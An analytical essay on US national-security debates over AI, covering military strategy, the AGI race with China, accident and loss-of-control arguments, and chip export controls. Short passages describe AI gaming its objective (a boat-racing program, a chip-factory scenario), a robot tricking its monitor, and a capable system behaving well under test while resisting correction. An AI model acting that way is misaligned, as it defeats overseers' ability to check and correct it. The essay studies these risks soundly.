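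They recommended more research on security, on robustness, and on interpretability, which helps people understand whether a system is working as intended. They also wanted an entirely new kind of testing, along with monitoring of systems in use and designs that limit the damage when one part fails. Every agency critical to national security, they said, should have a full-time senior official for responsible AI. They wanted the government to be able to catch flaws in time to prevent "inadvertent disasters".

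Safety researchers wanted some of the same work, but the commissioners had their own reason for it. They wrote that if AI systems often failed, leaders would not adopt them, operators would not use them and Congress would not fund them. This is also their best answer to anyone who thinks speed and safety must conflict, because soldiers will not use software they do not trust, so good testing can speed up adoption.

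In Chapter 4, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, NSCAI's commissioners judged that properly designed and tested autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war as long as a human authorized their use. They thought better target recognition could save lives, and cited a study finding that misidentification caused about half of the incidents in which US forces harmed civilians in Afghanistan. They opposed a global ban because states had not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, nobody could verify compliance without inspecting secret code, and Russia and China would probably break it.

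The commissioners did take accidents between armies seriously. Weapons might malfunction, misread a signal or interact in untested ways, and fighting could move too fast for people to calm things down. The commissioners wanted the United States to declare that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to do the same. They also proposed talks with both countries, "automated escalation tripwires" to stop machines from widening a conflict by themselves, and an agreement on autonomous systems modeled on the 1972 deal that set rules for US and Soviet ships meeting at sea.

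They saw that competition could make such accidents more likely by pressuring states to field untested systems and leave less time for human oversight. But they expected this mostly from Russia and China, and trusted the Pentagon's existing procedures. Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons* argues that they should have examined the danger to civilians more closely, since whoever launches a weapon that picks its own targets cannot know exactly what it will hit.

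Chapter 4 uses "loss of control" to mean a state losing control of its weapons, as it might of a warhead. AGI gets a short passage elsewhere. NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* said that AI had so far shown "narrow and deep competencies" that differed fundamentally from human abilities. The January draft was blunter and put breakthroughs in general AI "decades away", though it still said the country should work toward them. The final report also acknowledges that AGI could be dangerous and calls for research on value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values.

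NSCAI's *Final Report* lists its length as 756 pages with appendices, and chapter 4 takes up 18 of them, including four of endnotes. Chapters 4 and 7 are the only two of the sixteen chapters mainly about AI that malfunctions or escalates a conflict, though several others touch on responsible use. Page counts are a crude measure, but the commissioners treated accidents as a practical problem that good engineering and management could reduce, and a machine that resists correction as a research topic.

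### The Special Competitive Studies Project and AGI

Within four years, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) had a very different idea of when AGI would arrive. Its January memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), predicted that "the next level of AGI" would come that year. The memo presented AGI as the successor to electricity and digital computing, an economy-shaping technology in which the United States had to lead.

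SCSP compared the two countries on current technology, national ambition and infrastructure. The United States was ahead in models, chips and private investment, which in 2023 was almost nine times China's. China generated twice as much electricity and had more than three million 5G base stations and, in SCSP's judgment, a better-organized government. The memo called for several parallel "moonshot" programs, including a computing cluster for AGI on a military base near Washington under the command of a general. It also proposed that the National Security Council prepare options for destroying, disrupting or delaying hostile AGI systems.

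The dangers in the memo come from rivals, who might steal an American model or use their own to develop biological weapons, attack networks or spread propaganda. SCSP asked for international cooperation on AGI security and for norms to reduce global risks, but it did not discuss what to do if an American system pursued the wrong goal. This omission is more serious than it would have been in 2021, because SCSP wanted the government to acquire AGI quickly and use it for national security. A commission that thought AGI was decades away could have left the control problem to researchers.

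### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. It was one of three memos on AI, data and innovation from that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy calls military AI a race "for the foreseeable future", but it refers to "adversaries" and "the enemy" without naming China (Department of War, 2026).

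Hegseth ordered seven projects to produce a first demonstration within six months. One would develop AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, and another would give commercial models to three million military and civilian staff. The department would need to be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and suppliers' ability to support this would be a main purchasing criterion.

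In the best-known line, under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An AI researcher would read this as a decision to field systems that may pursue the wrong aims. But in a large bureaucracy, "alignment" often means agreement among offices, and Hegseth did not define the word.

The surrounding text suggests the bureaucratic meaning, agreement among offices. The sentence before is about learning speed, cycle times and adoption rates, and in the one after, Hegseth ordered the department's AI office to measure how quickly projects deploy. Elsewhere in the strategy, "aligned" and "aligns" refer to consistency with the president's AI plan and with the strategy itself. Hegseth discussed the behavior of models separately, under "Responsible AI", where he objected to ideological tuning and to suppliers' limits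 on lawful military use. But the whole document is about AI, and by 2026 the technical meaning was common enough that someone drafting it could well have had it in mind. The bureaucratic meaning is likelier, though the sentence is weak evidence either way of what Hegseth thought about misaligned AI.

Other passages show more clearly what Hegseth was willing to trade for speed. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers that the department must eliminate, along with slow contracting and hiring. He also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, whose office runs the board, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era," according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

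This weakens one of NSCAI's arguments. NSCAI trusted the Pentagon to field safe autonomous weapons partly because a 2012 directive requires senior officials to approve them and calls for new tests after certain changes. That directive is department policy, so the new board appears able to waive parts of it. The commissioners had worried that competition would push Russia and China to cut back on testing, but five years later an American defense secretary cited the race as a reason to remove obstacles, including testing. A defender of the strategy could reply that much Pentagon certification is slow paperwork that finds few faults, and that trying software in the field reveals more of them. That is a good defense if the board removes the paperwork and keeps the tests that work, but the strategy gives no criteria for distinguishing them.

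### Is China racing to build AGI?

Hegseth describes a race to put AI to military use, and his strategy does not mention AGI. SCSP is concerned with who builds AGI first. Evidence that China is in one of these races may not show that it is in the other.

SCSP wrote that China had at least two national programs that openly aimed to achieve AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. It cited the institutes' own websites, which show that Chinese institutions work on AGI, but not that the Chinese government has made AGI a priority or given the institutes funding close to that of a Manhattan Project. SCSP also cited Xi Jinping's wish to lead the world by 2030, but its source was the 2017 State Council plan, which set that goal for AI in general.

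The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress for a Manhattan-style program to acquire AGI. A journalist replied soon afterward, in November 2024, with the essay *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, which called the evidence for such a race "threadbare". According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, the idea of a race with China is also central to the Trump administration's case for loosening AI rules.

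China's more recent plans focus mostly on using AI. The State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. In October 2025, the Communist Party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, called for AI+ throughout the economy, a commanding position in industrial applications, and extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips. The plans show that the government wants to compete, and they support NSCAI's premise that advantage goes to whoever adopts AI faster, but they are much weaker evidence that Beijing is racing to AGI.

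Some Chinese companies say openly that they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that it was the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that it was Alibaba's main objective in AI. American companies say the same, and in both countries talk of AGI helps to attract staff and investors. Liang's and Wu's statements do not show what Beijing would fund or permit.

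The difference in resources between the United States and China is large. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026 alone, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), although that total includes warehouses. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. A government determined to reach AGI first would presumably want to close that gap, but a shortage of advanced chips could hold it back, so low spending on compute is poor evidence that China's government lacks that ambition.

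People who fear falling behind can reasonably reply that capability matters more than declared intent. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was only about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. If that is right, a Chinese company could reach AGI soon after an American one without any order from Beijing. In SCSP's own comparison, the United States was leading without a named national AGI program, so China may not need one either.

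The three-month figure leaves out models that the leading companies have not released, so the real gap may be wider. Even if the figure is right, it shows only that China is close, not that it is racing. That distinction hardly matters to a general preparing to face Chinese drones, which are as dangerous whatever their makers intended, but it matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to slow down the most advanced work. If Beijing is determined to reach AGI first, an American pause would give it a chance to take the lead. If it mainly wants AI in factories, hospitals and the armed forces, it may have less reason to refuse limits on the most powerful systems, and the United States could find that out by proposing some.

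## The view that accidents and loss of control are security threats

People who feared falling behind China mostly assumed that a lead in AI would make the United States safer. Richard Danzig, secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, questioned that assumption in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). He accepted that the military had good reasons to want better technology than any opponent, but wrote that "superiority is not synonymous with security". He expected the American security establishment to lose control of some of what it built, more than once and in different ways, even if it stayed ahead.

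### Danzig's argument

Danzig expected trouble from accidents, sabotage and what he called emergent effects. In an accident, a program might mistake a construction worker's pipe for a rocket launcher. A saboteur might slip false examples into a program's training data. Emergent effects are harms that appear only when the parts of a system work together.

His example of an emergent effect, in Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), was the start of the First World War. By 1914 the great powers had railroads, telegraphs, mass mobilization and quick-firing guns, but nobody had used them all together on such a scale. Although the railroads and telegraphs worked as intended, an army that mobilized first could strike before the other side was ready, so every government felt pressure to move early. When the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia but not France,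 his generals told him that changing the plan would throw the army into chaos.

Danzig argued that superiority in military technology, usually defended as a way to deter attack, does nothing to prevent mistakes. Deterrence, he said, only discourages people who mean harm. He also pointed out that such technology spreads soon after its invention, often to countries that spend less on safety than the United States does. Each new owner adds possible interactions between countries' automated systems. Going from two countries to ten raises the number of pairs that can react to each other from one to 45.

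A faster race gives less careful people more dangerous machines sooner. It also helps saboteurs, because people come to depend on a technology before anyone has secured it. Danzig thought this had already happened with computer networks, where adding security afterward was extremely expensive and perhaps impossible.

Pentagon officials, including Robert Work, had promised that a human would make decisions about lethal force. Danzig thought this safeguard was of little and declining benefit. A missile crew relies on a screen, so if the computer misreads the radar, the person giving the order has no independent way to know. Breaking Defense illustrated the point with the Patriot missile in Iraq in 2003. The system misidentified a British jet as hostile, the operator did not override it in time, and both of the jet's crewmen died. The Army then told its Patriot crews to take the missiles off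 automatic, but one unit misunderstood an order and switched automatic mode back on, and a US Navy pilot died.

Danzig was still making this argument seven years later. In a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he said that a president would have about 30 minutes to decide whether to answer a nuclear attack. The president would rely on satellites and computer models he was unlikely to understand, and they might largely shape his decision before he made it.

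The nuclear age also provides examples of simple mistakes. American scientists underestimated the yield of a bomb they tested at Bikini Atoll and exposed more than 600 people to fallout, and the Air Force accidentally dropped two nuclear bombs on North Carolina, neither of which detonated. These cases show that competent organizations have accidents with technology they consider vital, but not how often AI will cause accidents. Danzig wrote that nobody could estimate the risks reliably, so an official who accepts his argument has no way to work out how much speed is worth giving up.

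His remedies assumed that accidents would happen anyway. He wanted the armed forces to shift some of their planning from enemy attacks to mistakes. He also wanted engineers to design systems that do less harm when they fail, for example by building in off switches. Stuxnet, the software that attacked Iran's nuclear program, was set to shut down after a certain time. His most difficult proposal was for the United States to work with its opponents on reporting accidents, sharing controls, making joint contingency plans and eventually agreeing on treaties.

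Danzig credited nuclear arms control with helping to keep the number of nuclear powers at nine, when many experts in the 1960s had expected dozens. But he said nuclear weapons were easier to control than AI because they cannot copy themselves or change their own code.

Danzig reprinted a checklist that Jason Matheny used at the intelligence research agency IARPA before starting a new program. Its questions include how long a major power, or a terrorist group with al Qaeda's resources, would need to turn the technology into a weapon, whether the agency would regret the invention if someone stole it, how foreign spies might misread the program, and whether defenses could be developed first. Danzig's concerns had some standing inside the government. A program manager from IARPA and an office director from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, joined him on the panel at the paper's launch, according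 to CNAS's *“Technology Roulette” Report Launch* (2018).

### The case for CSET

Open Philanthropy paid for outreach about Danzig's paper, and cited the paper in 2019 when it explained its founding grant to CSET. It shared Danzig's view that policymakers in security and foreign policy were often "overly focused on technological superiority". Open Philanthropy wrote that some of the most important risks from advanced AI were accidents or emergent effects, such as arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a state attacks early because it fears its weapons will soon be useless. It thought a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make these risks much worse, and that well-advised officials could reduce them.

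Open Philanthropy also worried that the risks of advanced AI were so speculative and poorly understood that CSET might be starting too early to give useful advice. CSET might also draw attention to AI and so bring about heavy government involvement, particularly regulation, which could be premature and harmful, but the foundation trusted it to communicate carefully. In 2019, this major funder of AI safety research wanted security officials to worry more about accidents but did not yet want them to regulate AI.

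CSET's first listed goal was to assess technology around the world, especially in countries of interest to American policymakers. It turned to accidents in July 2021 with *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner 2021), which described how AI systems fail and what the failures might look like in practice.

Unfamiliar input can make a system malfunction, which they called a failure of robustness. In one of their invented scenarios, an American missile-defense program mistakes an odd glare over the Bering Strait for a series of missile launches and fires interceptors. Chinese radar detects the interceptors, and Chinese commanders, believing they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike.

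The boat-racing program that collected points instead of finishing the race is an example of a specification failure. Arnold and Toner imagined a costlier one at a chip factory, where managers tell their software to minimize unplanned stoppages on the packaging line. The software overheats and destroys the machines that make the chips. With nothing to package, the line never starts, so it has no unplanned stoppages.

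Failures of assurance happen when people cannot properly monitor or override a system, sometimes because it is too fast for them and sometimes because it has worked so well that they have stopped checking it.

Arnold and Toner based most of their scenarios on real but smaller incidents. They expected serious accidents to be more likely under competitive pressure or where many users relied on copies of one model. They wanted the government to collect reports of AI accidents, as it does for aviation, and to build a national testbed. They also saw accident prevention as a possible subject for talks with China, which faces the same risks.

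### Racing to field unsafe systems

Danzig's argument holds even if every military tests its systems carefully. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who ran CNAS's technology program, was more worried that militaries would cut testing short. In *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019), he wrote that the real danger for each country was the perception of a race leading everyone to deploy unsafe systems.

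Scharre did not think there was an AI arms race in the strict sense. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he used a definition that requires military spending to grow abnormally fast, by more than 10 percent a year. An outside estimate put the Pentagon's AI research at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, or about 0.7 percent of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1 percent. Both shares are small, but the definition depends on growth, so they do not show whether the spending met it.

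Scharre's best evidence on testing comes from the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. The Government Accountability Office found that "schedule pressures" had led the program to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous kind of airflow around the rotors. That airflow later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. He added that armed forces accept accidents as part of their work. Between 2006 and 2020, accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 American service members, nearly a third of all who died.

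The Osprey case supports Scharre's claim that militaries will skip tests when they are in a hurry. But the program manager blamed a funding deadline, and no foreign competitor was about to field a better tiltrotor. If budgets and schedules are enough to make people skip tests, an agreement with China to slow down would remove only part of the pressure to skip them.

Scharre also worried about the speed of fighting. Trading programs have caused "flash crashes", in which prices collapse within minutes, and regulators now halt trading automatically when prices move too fast. Scharre warned in Foreign Policy (2018) that a "flash war" would have no such fail-safe. States would have to agree on one themselves, while each had reason to automate more to keep up. Work had raised the same problem, asking what the United States should do if its competitors' machines made faster decisions, "even if they're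 bad".

### Biological weapons and other misuse

The questions about theft and terrorism on Matheny's checklist concern misuse, a danger he and Eric Schmidt could agree on. According to the Hoover Institution, they wrote a report with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the historian Philip Zelikow that urged the United States and like-minded countries to prepare a joint response to bad actors who turn AI into a weapon.

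Evidence of dangerous AI abilities has grown fastest in biosecurity, Matheny's old field. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers 2025), a CNAS report, describes a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories on which OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of the experts in 2025. Most virologists in a survey had not expected any model to beat a top team until after 2030. Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, so the score does not show that a beginner could make a virus. But in October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported using openly available AI tools to redesign toxins, including ricin, so that the designs passed the software DNA makers use to screen for dangerous orders.

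### The Gladstone report

Gladstone AI made the most far-reaching proposals in *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), its report for the State Department. Harris, Harris and Beall warned of two catastrophic dangers: that someone would turn advanced AI into a weapon, and that its developers would lose control of it. Like Danzig, they saw racing as a danger, but they focused on competition among AI companies, mainly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which they said made both dangers worse.

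Gladstone was a four-person firm, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. Over thirteen months the authors spoke with more than 200 people in the American, British and Canadian governments, cloud companies, AI safety organizations and the leading AI companies. Some of the contacts at the AI companies were informal. Such conversations are a good way to learn what insiders worry about privately, but they cannot show how common a worry is.

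The authors also asked experts at the leading companies to estimate the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. The answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent, according to ABC17 News, and the authors warned that these informal estimates were probably biased. No such incident occurred that year, but this is a weak test of the estimates, since even the highest one implied an 80 percent chance of that outcome.

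*Defense in Depth* sets out five lines of effort:

| Line of effort | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Interim safeguards, for one to three years | An observatory to follow advanced AI; temporary safety rules for developers; controls on the supply of chips and other inputs |
| Preparedness | Training for officials, warning signs to watch for and contingency plans |
| Research | Federal money for AI safety, including alignment methods that would still work on AGI |
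| Law | A new agency with the power to license AI development; civil and criminal liability; emergency powers |
| International rules | Safeguards in international law, an agency to verify them and joint supply controls with allies |

To decide how strict the rules should be, the authors borrowed the idea of "breakout time" from nuclear policy, where it means how long a country would need to make the material for a bomb. In their version, it is how long someone would need to train a system from scratch that matches the current best. They sketched rules that would keep this at 18 months for a model like GPT-4, even on worst-case assumptions. If an unlicensed group began training one, the government would have up to that long to find out and respond. Better chips and training methods shorten the breakout time, so regulators would have to keep tightening the rules to maintain it.

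Open Philanthropy had feared this kind of heavy regulation in 2019. The Gladstone report described the regulation as proportionate to the danger, but conceded that too much could harm innovation and competitiveness.

According to a notice on the title page, the authors are responsible for the contents, and their views do not reflect those of the State Department or the US government. The commission shows that one bureau wanted the question studied, but it is not evidence that the department accepted the report's conclusions.

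### Systems that fail and systems with the wrong aims

Danzig used "loss of control" to mean complicated military technology producing results nobody planned. The Gladstone report also used the term, but was mainly concerned with a misaligned AGI so capable that nobody can contain it.

Technical progress affects the two dangers differently. A better vision program will mistake glare for a missile less often, but a system with the wrong aim becomes more dangerous as it improves, because it gets better at pursuing that aim.

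Testing is also less good at revealing that a system has the wrong aims. Engineers can test how a vision program handles glare by showing it thousands of pictures and counting its mistakes. But a capable system with an aim of its own might behave well during a test because that helps it reach the aim later. Arnold and Toner mention a simple laboratory case in which a robot learned to trick the person monitoring it into thinking it was succeeding.

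Accidents and loss of control can both begin with a failure of specification. The software in the imaginary chip factory has the wrong aim, but its managers can still switch it off. Anyone who expects misaligned AI to escape human control also has to accept safety researchers' argument that a more capable system would resist correction.

| Source | AI that fails in use | Advanced AI with its own aims |
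|---|---|---|
| Danzig | Main subject | An extreme case, less likely than error |
| Open Philanthropy, on CSET | Accidents and emergent effects | Not mentioned separately |
| Scharre, 2019 | Main subject | "No need to fear a robot uprising" |
| Arnold and Toner | Main subject | A system might learn to resist control; one sentence |
| Harris and colleagues | Fatal accidents in an arms race | A main subject, along with weapons |
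| Egan and colleagues | AI incidents of many kinds | Loss of control as one possible consequence |

Beall was a former Pentagon official, so concern about misaligned AGI extended beyond people from AI companies. Other security specialists became interested in AGI because of its effects on the balance of power. RAND's Jim Mitre described this kind of problem to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million of the best programmers. He was concerned that such a model would upset the balance between attack and defense in cyberspace, which could happen even if it obeyed every instruction.

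### Would ordinary testing be enough?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, think that talk of alignment has made military AI less safe. Their 2025 paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argues that engineers already know how to decide whether a dangerous machine is safe enough. Society first decides how much risk it will accept for a particular use, and engineers then have to produce evidence that the machine stays below that level. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed a ceiling for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. The strictest level on one engineering scale for safety equipment allows at most one failure in every 10,000 times the equipment has to work.

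Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have replaced this discipline with general tests of what a model can do. The companies also make promises, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the words or giving a number. Khlaaf and West fault the Pentagon for following the same approach in Task Force Lima, its group for evaluating AI models for defense. They also think that using "safety" to mean alignment has made it easier for politicians to dismiss every kind of safety as "hand-wringing".

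This objection is strong against anyone who would let a general-purpose model choose targets because it did well on a set of puzzles, but it has little force against Danzig or Scharre, who also wanted thorough testing for real conditions. Khlaaf and West accuse AI safety advocates of using an arms race to speed up military adoption. That charge does not fit the Gladstone report, which called for licenses and limits.

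Ordinary testing may not be enough. Arnold and Toner pointed out that a modern AI system performs millions or billions of calculations for each action, so it is impossible to test every case. Testing a sample shows how the system behaves on average but gives no assurance about extreme cases. Enemies will also look for situations the testers never tried.

Khlaaf and West can answer that the armed forces should not use a system they cannot validate. That is a good answer for weapons, but it helps less with a frontier model that a company is still training, because their method starts from a specific use and nobody has chosen one yet.

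### Is loss of control too speculative?

Khlaaf and West also call the existential risks speculative. If there were a 1 percent chance each year of a disaster that killed one person in a hundred, each person's annual chance of dying from it would be one in 10,000, which is exactly Starr's ceiling. Even a fairly small chance of catastrophe would therefore be a serious concern under his method, but the method requires a probability supported by evidence, and Gladstone's figure of 4 to 20 percent does not meet that standard.

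Egan and colleagues reply that for many AI risks the government cannot wait for full evidence, because safeguards take time to develop. They point to forecasts that underestimated AI progress. In 2022, experts and forecasters gave AI a 2.3 to 8.6 percent chance of officially winning a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and a Google system did so that July.

Forecasting errors like these are a good reason to prepare early for misuse, which depends mainly on what AI can do. They are less informative about misalignment, which also depends on the system's aims. The laboratory cases that Arnold and Toner cite are more relevant there because they show that training can easily produce the wrong aim, though those systems were too weak to prevent anyone from correcting them.

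### Would safety slow adoption?

A third objection is that worrying about accidents will slow the military down. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy listed testing and certification among the obstacles to remove. Scharre had warned of this kind of pressure, but the strategy does not show that anyone has fielded an unsafe system as a result.

Egan and colleagues answer that progress depends on managing risk. In their account, federal oversight of aviation safety reassured passengers and helped the industry expand, though they admit that AI has less obvious ways to fail than an aircraft. They also cite the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, after which the United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years.

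Three Mile Island is an awkward example for people who see AI accidents as a security threat. By their own account, the reactor's containment worked as designed and nobody died, yet the public turned against nuclear power. Good safeguards may prevent a disaster without preserving public trust. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) made a stronger argument in 2021, that soldiers will not use systems that often fail.

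Danzig now wants the Pentagon to move faster. He told ChinaTalk in 2025 that it did not need a wake-up call about AI but did need "to get out of bed". He was skeptical of the concept of AGI and thought that waiting for it had become an excuse for delay. His main concern was cybersecurity, where a country that adopts a new model first is safer because it can repair its own software before anyone attacks it.

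But he also wanted the United States to be able to hide means of attack in its opponents' software as a deterrent. In the same interview he warned that a government hit by an AI cyberattack might not know whether the cause was a deliberate attack, a malfunction or something like a laboratory escape. Planted software would make that confusion more likely, so his plan for moving fast depends on the agreements with opponents that he had proposed in 2018.

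## The view that an American lead buys time for safety

Holding China back in AI appealed to people who feared Chinese power and to some who feared AI itself. The latter reasoned that if American companies were far enough ahead, they could stop to fix a dangerous system and still keep their lead. Former CSET researchers in the Biden White House helped the government cut China off from the best AI chips in October 2022, though they mostly gave reasons other than buying time for safety.

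The argument has four premises:

- Governments can restrict compute, because only a few companies make the best chips and the machines that produce them.
- Restricting compute keeps the United States ahead in AI.
- A country that is ahead can afford to slow down when a system looks dangerous.
- The leader will in fact slow down, and not just try to get further ahead.

There is a good deal of evidence about chips, but much less about whether American companies and officials would ever use a lead to take more time for safety.

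### The chip papers

Saif Khan pointed to a weakness in China's chip industry in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019). Only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the photolithography machines needed to print the circuits of advanced chips onto silicon.

Two months later, in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, his CSET colleague Carrick Flynn (2020) rejected controls on general AI software, which companies were already giving away online, and recommended controls on chipmaking equipment. American, Japanese and Dutch companies had 94 percent of that market. One type of photolithography machine cost $116 million, and its only maker built a few dozen a year, so it was hard to copy, steal or smuggle.

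Flynn advised against broad controls on AI chips until exports of chipmaking equipment were controlled. His example was the TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. When export controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for it, Chinese engineers used their own, and the machine was the fastest in the world for two years. Hundreds of millions of dollars that Intel might have earned went to the Chinese chip industry.

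In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) put China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity at about 15 percent, or 3 percent when they gave more weight to advanced chips. They estimated that strict controls on chipmaking equipment would cut the weighted share to 0.2 percent. They still wanted democracies to sell China chips for peaceful commercial use, so that Chinese factories would not gain those customers.

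Ben Buchanan made the case for focusing on chips. His 2020 paper for CSET, *The AI Triad*, divided machine learning into data, algorithms and computing power. He thought people overrated data, which others compared to oil. Gupta and Reddie (2026), who criticize this approach in *The LLM Mirage*, write that he saw compute as America's durable advantage because few places make advanced chips and governments can control their export. In the summer of 2020, he called advanced compute "a powerful point of leverage between nations" in a Foreign Affairs article, *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*.

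Buchanan said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that he had been convinced by research on scaling laws, the mathematical relationships that describe how language models improve predictably as developers increase their size, training data and compute. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote the best-known paper on scaling laws in 2020.

Khan and Flynn were mainly concerned with weapons, surveillance and human rights. They wanted China to depend on democracies for chips so that democracies could refuse to supply its military and surveillance agencies. Khan argued for dependence again in a 2021 CSET brief, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, and CSET said the United States could use its leverage to promote the "beneficial use" of AI. That phrase might include safety, but Khan and Flynn did not argue in 2020 that a lead would give anyone time to make AI safe.

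### "As large of a lead as possible"

In 2021 Buchanan, Chhabra, Khan and Matheny went from CSET to the Biden administration, and McGuire joined them from NSCAI's staff. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) interviewed 33 former officials for a history of Biden's China policy. It found that the National Security Council's technology staff expected AI's abilities to grow exponentially with computing power, so that a small early restriction would make a large difference later. Senior officials approved their strategy that summer, but disputes between departments and lobbying by chip companies delayed the controls for more than a year.

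Three weeks before the controls came out, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called for "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips at an SCSP summit (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said the United States had previously tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" in certain key technologies. NSCAI had recommended much the same for chips a year earlier.

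The change had a technical reason. A company that cannot buy the newest chips can connect many older ones instead. If an older chip is a quarter as fast, four of them can replace one new chip, though they use more electricity. A rule that let China buy chips two generations old would therefore have let it buy the computing power of the newest ones, at a higher price.

Sullivan's own reasons were military and economic. He talked about military modernization, stolen technology and a Russian army that had to take chips from dishwashers, and he did not mention dangerous AI. His aim of a lead "as large as possible" also fits badly with a plan to buy time for safety. If a safety project takes four months, the lead has to cover four months plus a margin for error. Sullivan's aim has no upper limit, so an official who follows it can always find a reason to keep the lead instead of using it for safety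 work.

### The controls of October 7, 2022

The Commerce Department's new rule restricted sales to China of powerful AI chips, the equipment to make them, and goods for building supercomputers. Sellers had to apply for a license, which the department would refuse by default. The rule defined a restricted chip by its total processing power and the speed at which it could exchange data with other chips. That speed matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips at once, which must constantly share results.

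The department used the foreign direct product rule to reach sellers abroad. The rule covers goods made anywhere if American technology helped to make them, so it lets Washington stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from sending chips to China even though they never pass through the United States. The first Trump administration had used the rule in 2020, after companies got around its earlier ban on sales to Huawei by shipping from other countries, according to The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials.

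Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, but his staff wanted the Netherlands and Japan to join. That August, China held large military exercises around Taiwan in response to a visit by House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, and the administration decided to act before the two countries had agreed. It privately told Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, that the company would need a license to sell its A100 and H100 in China. The Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to follow in January 2023, though their restrictions were weaker.

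Nvidia designed two modified chips for China, the A800 and H800, that exchanged data slowly enough to stay within the limits. The Commerce Department banned both in October 2023 by dropping the test of data-exchange speed, since both chips exceeded the limit for total processing power. To catch less powerful chips, it added a test of performance density, roughly how much processing power a chip packs into its area. In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he would have liked to use the density test from the start and restrict the memory sooner. In 2025 the second Trump administration reopened some AI chip sales to China.

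### How much AGI mattered

Officials have given different accounts of how much they were thinking about AGI in 2022. According to the Carnegie Endowment's history, Biden officials considered the restrictions essential to winning a race to AGI. Chhabra told Schneider in 2025 that the development of language models had been "a big focus". But he said the easiest point for people to understand at the time was that computers with these chips could model nuclear explosions or help design weapons. He added that this was true, but not on a scale that export controls would really affect.

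Buchanan has been more guarded. He told ChinaTalk that the chip controls made sense without any assumption about AGI and that everything in the official justification was true. In *International AI Policy* (2024), a public interview at the think tank CSIS, Gregory Allen pointed out that a regulation has to state the reasons the law requires, which may not be all the reasons officials have, and asked whether Buchanan had been thinking about frontier AI in 2022. Buchanan said he had been convinced of its importance since before he joined the government, but declined to speak for his colleagues.

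These accounts are compatible, because an official who expected AGI could still talk about nuclear weapons, an argument that did not depend on a forecast. A Carnegie Endowment study of export policy (2024) found that the idea of strict control was particularly influential among security officials and analysts who expected AI to become dramatically more powerful soon. But Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, told The Wire China that the military rationale was "a nice lie" and that the controls were really about economic competition.

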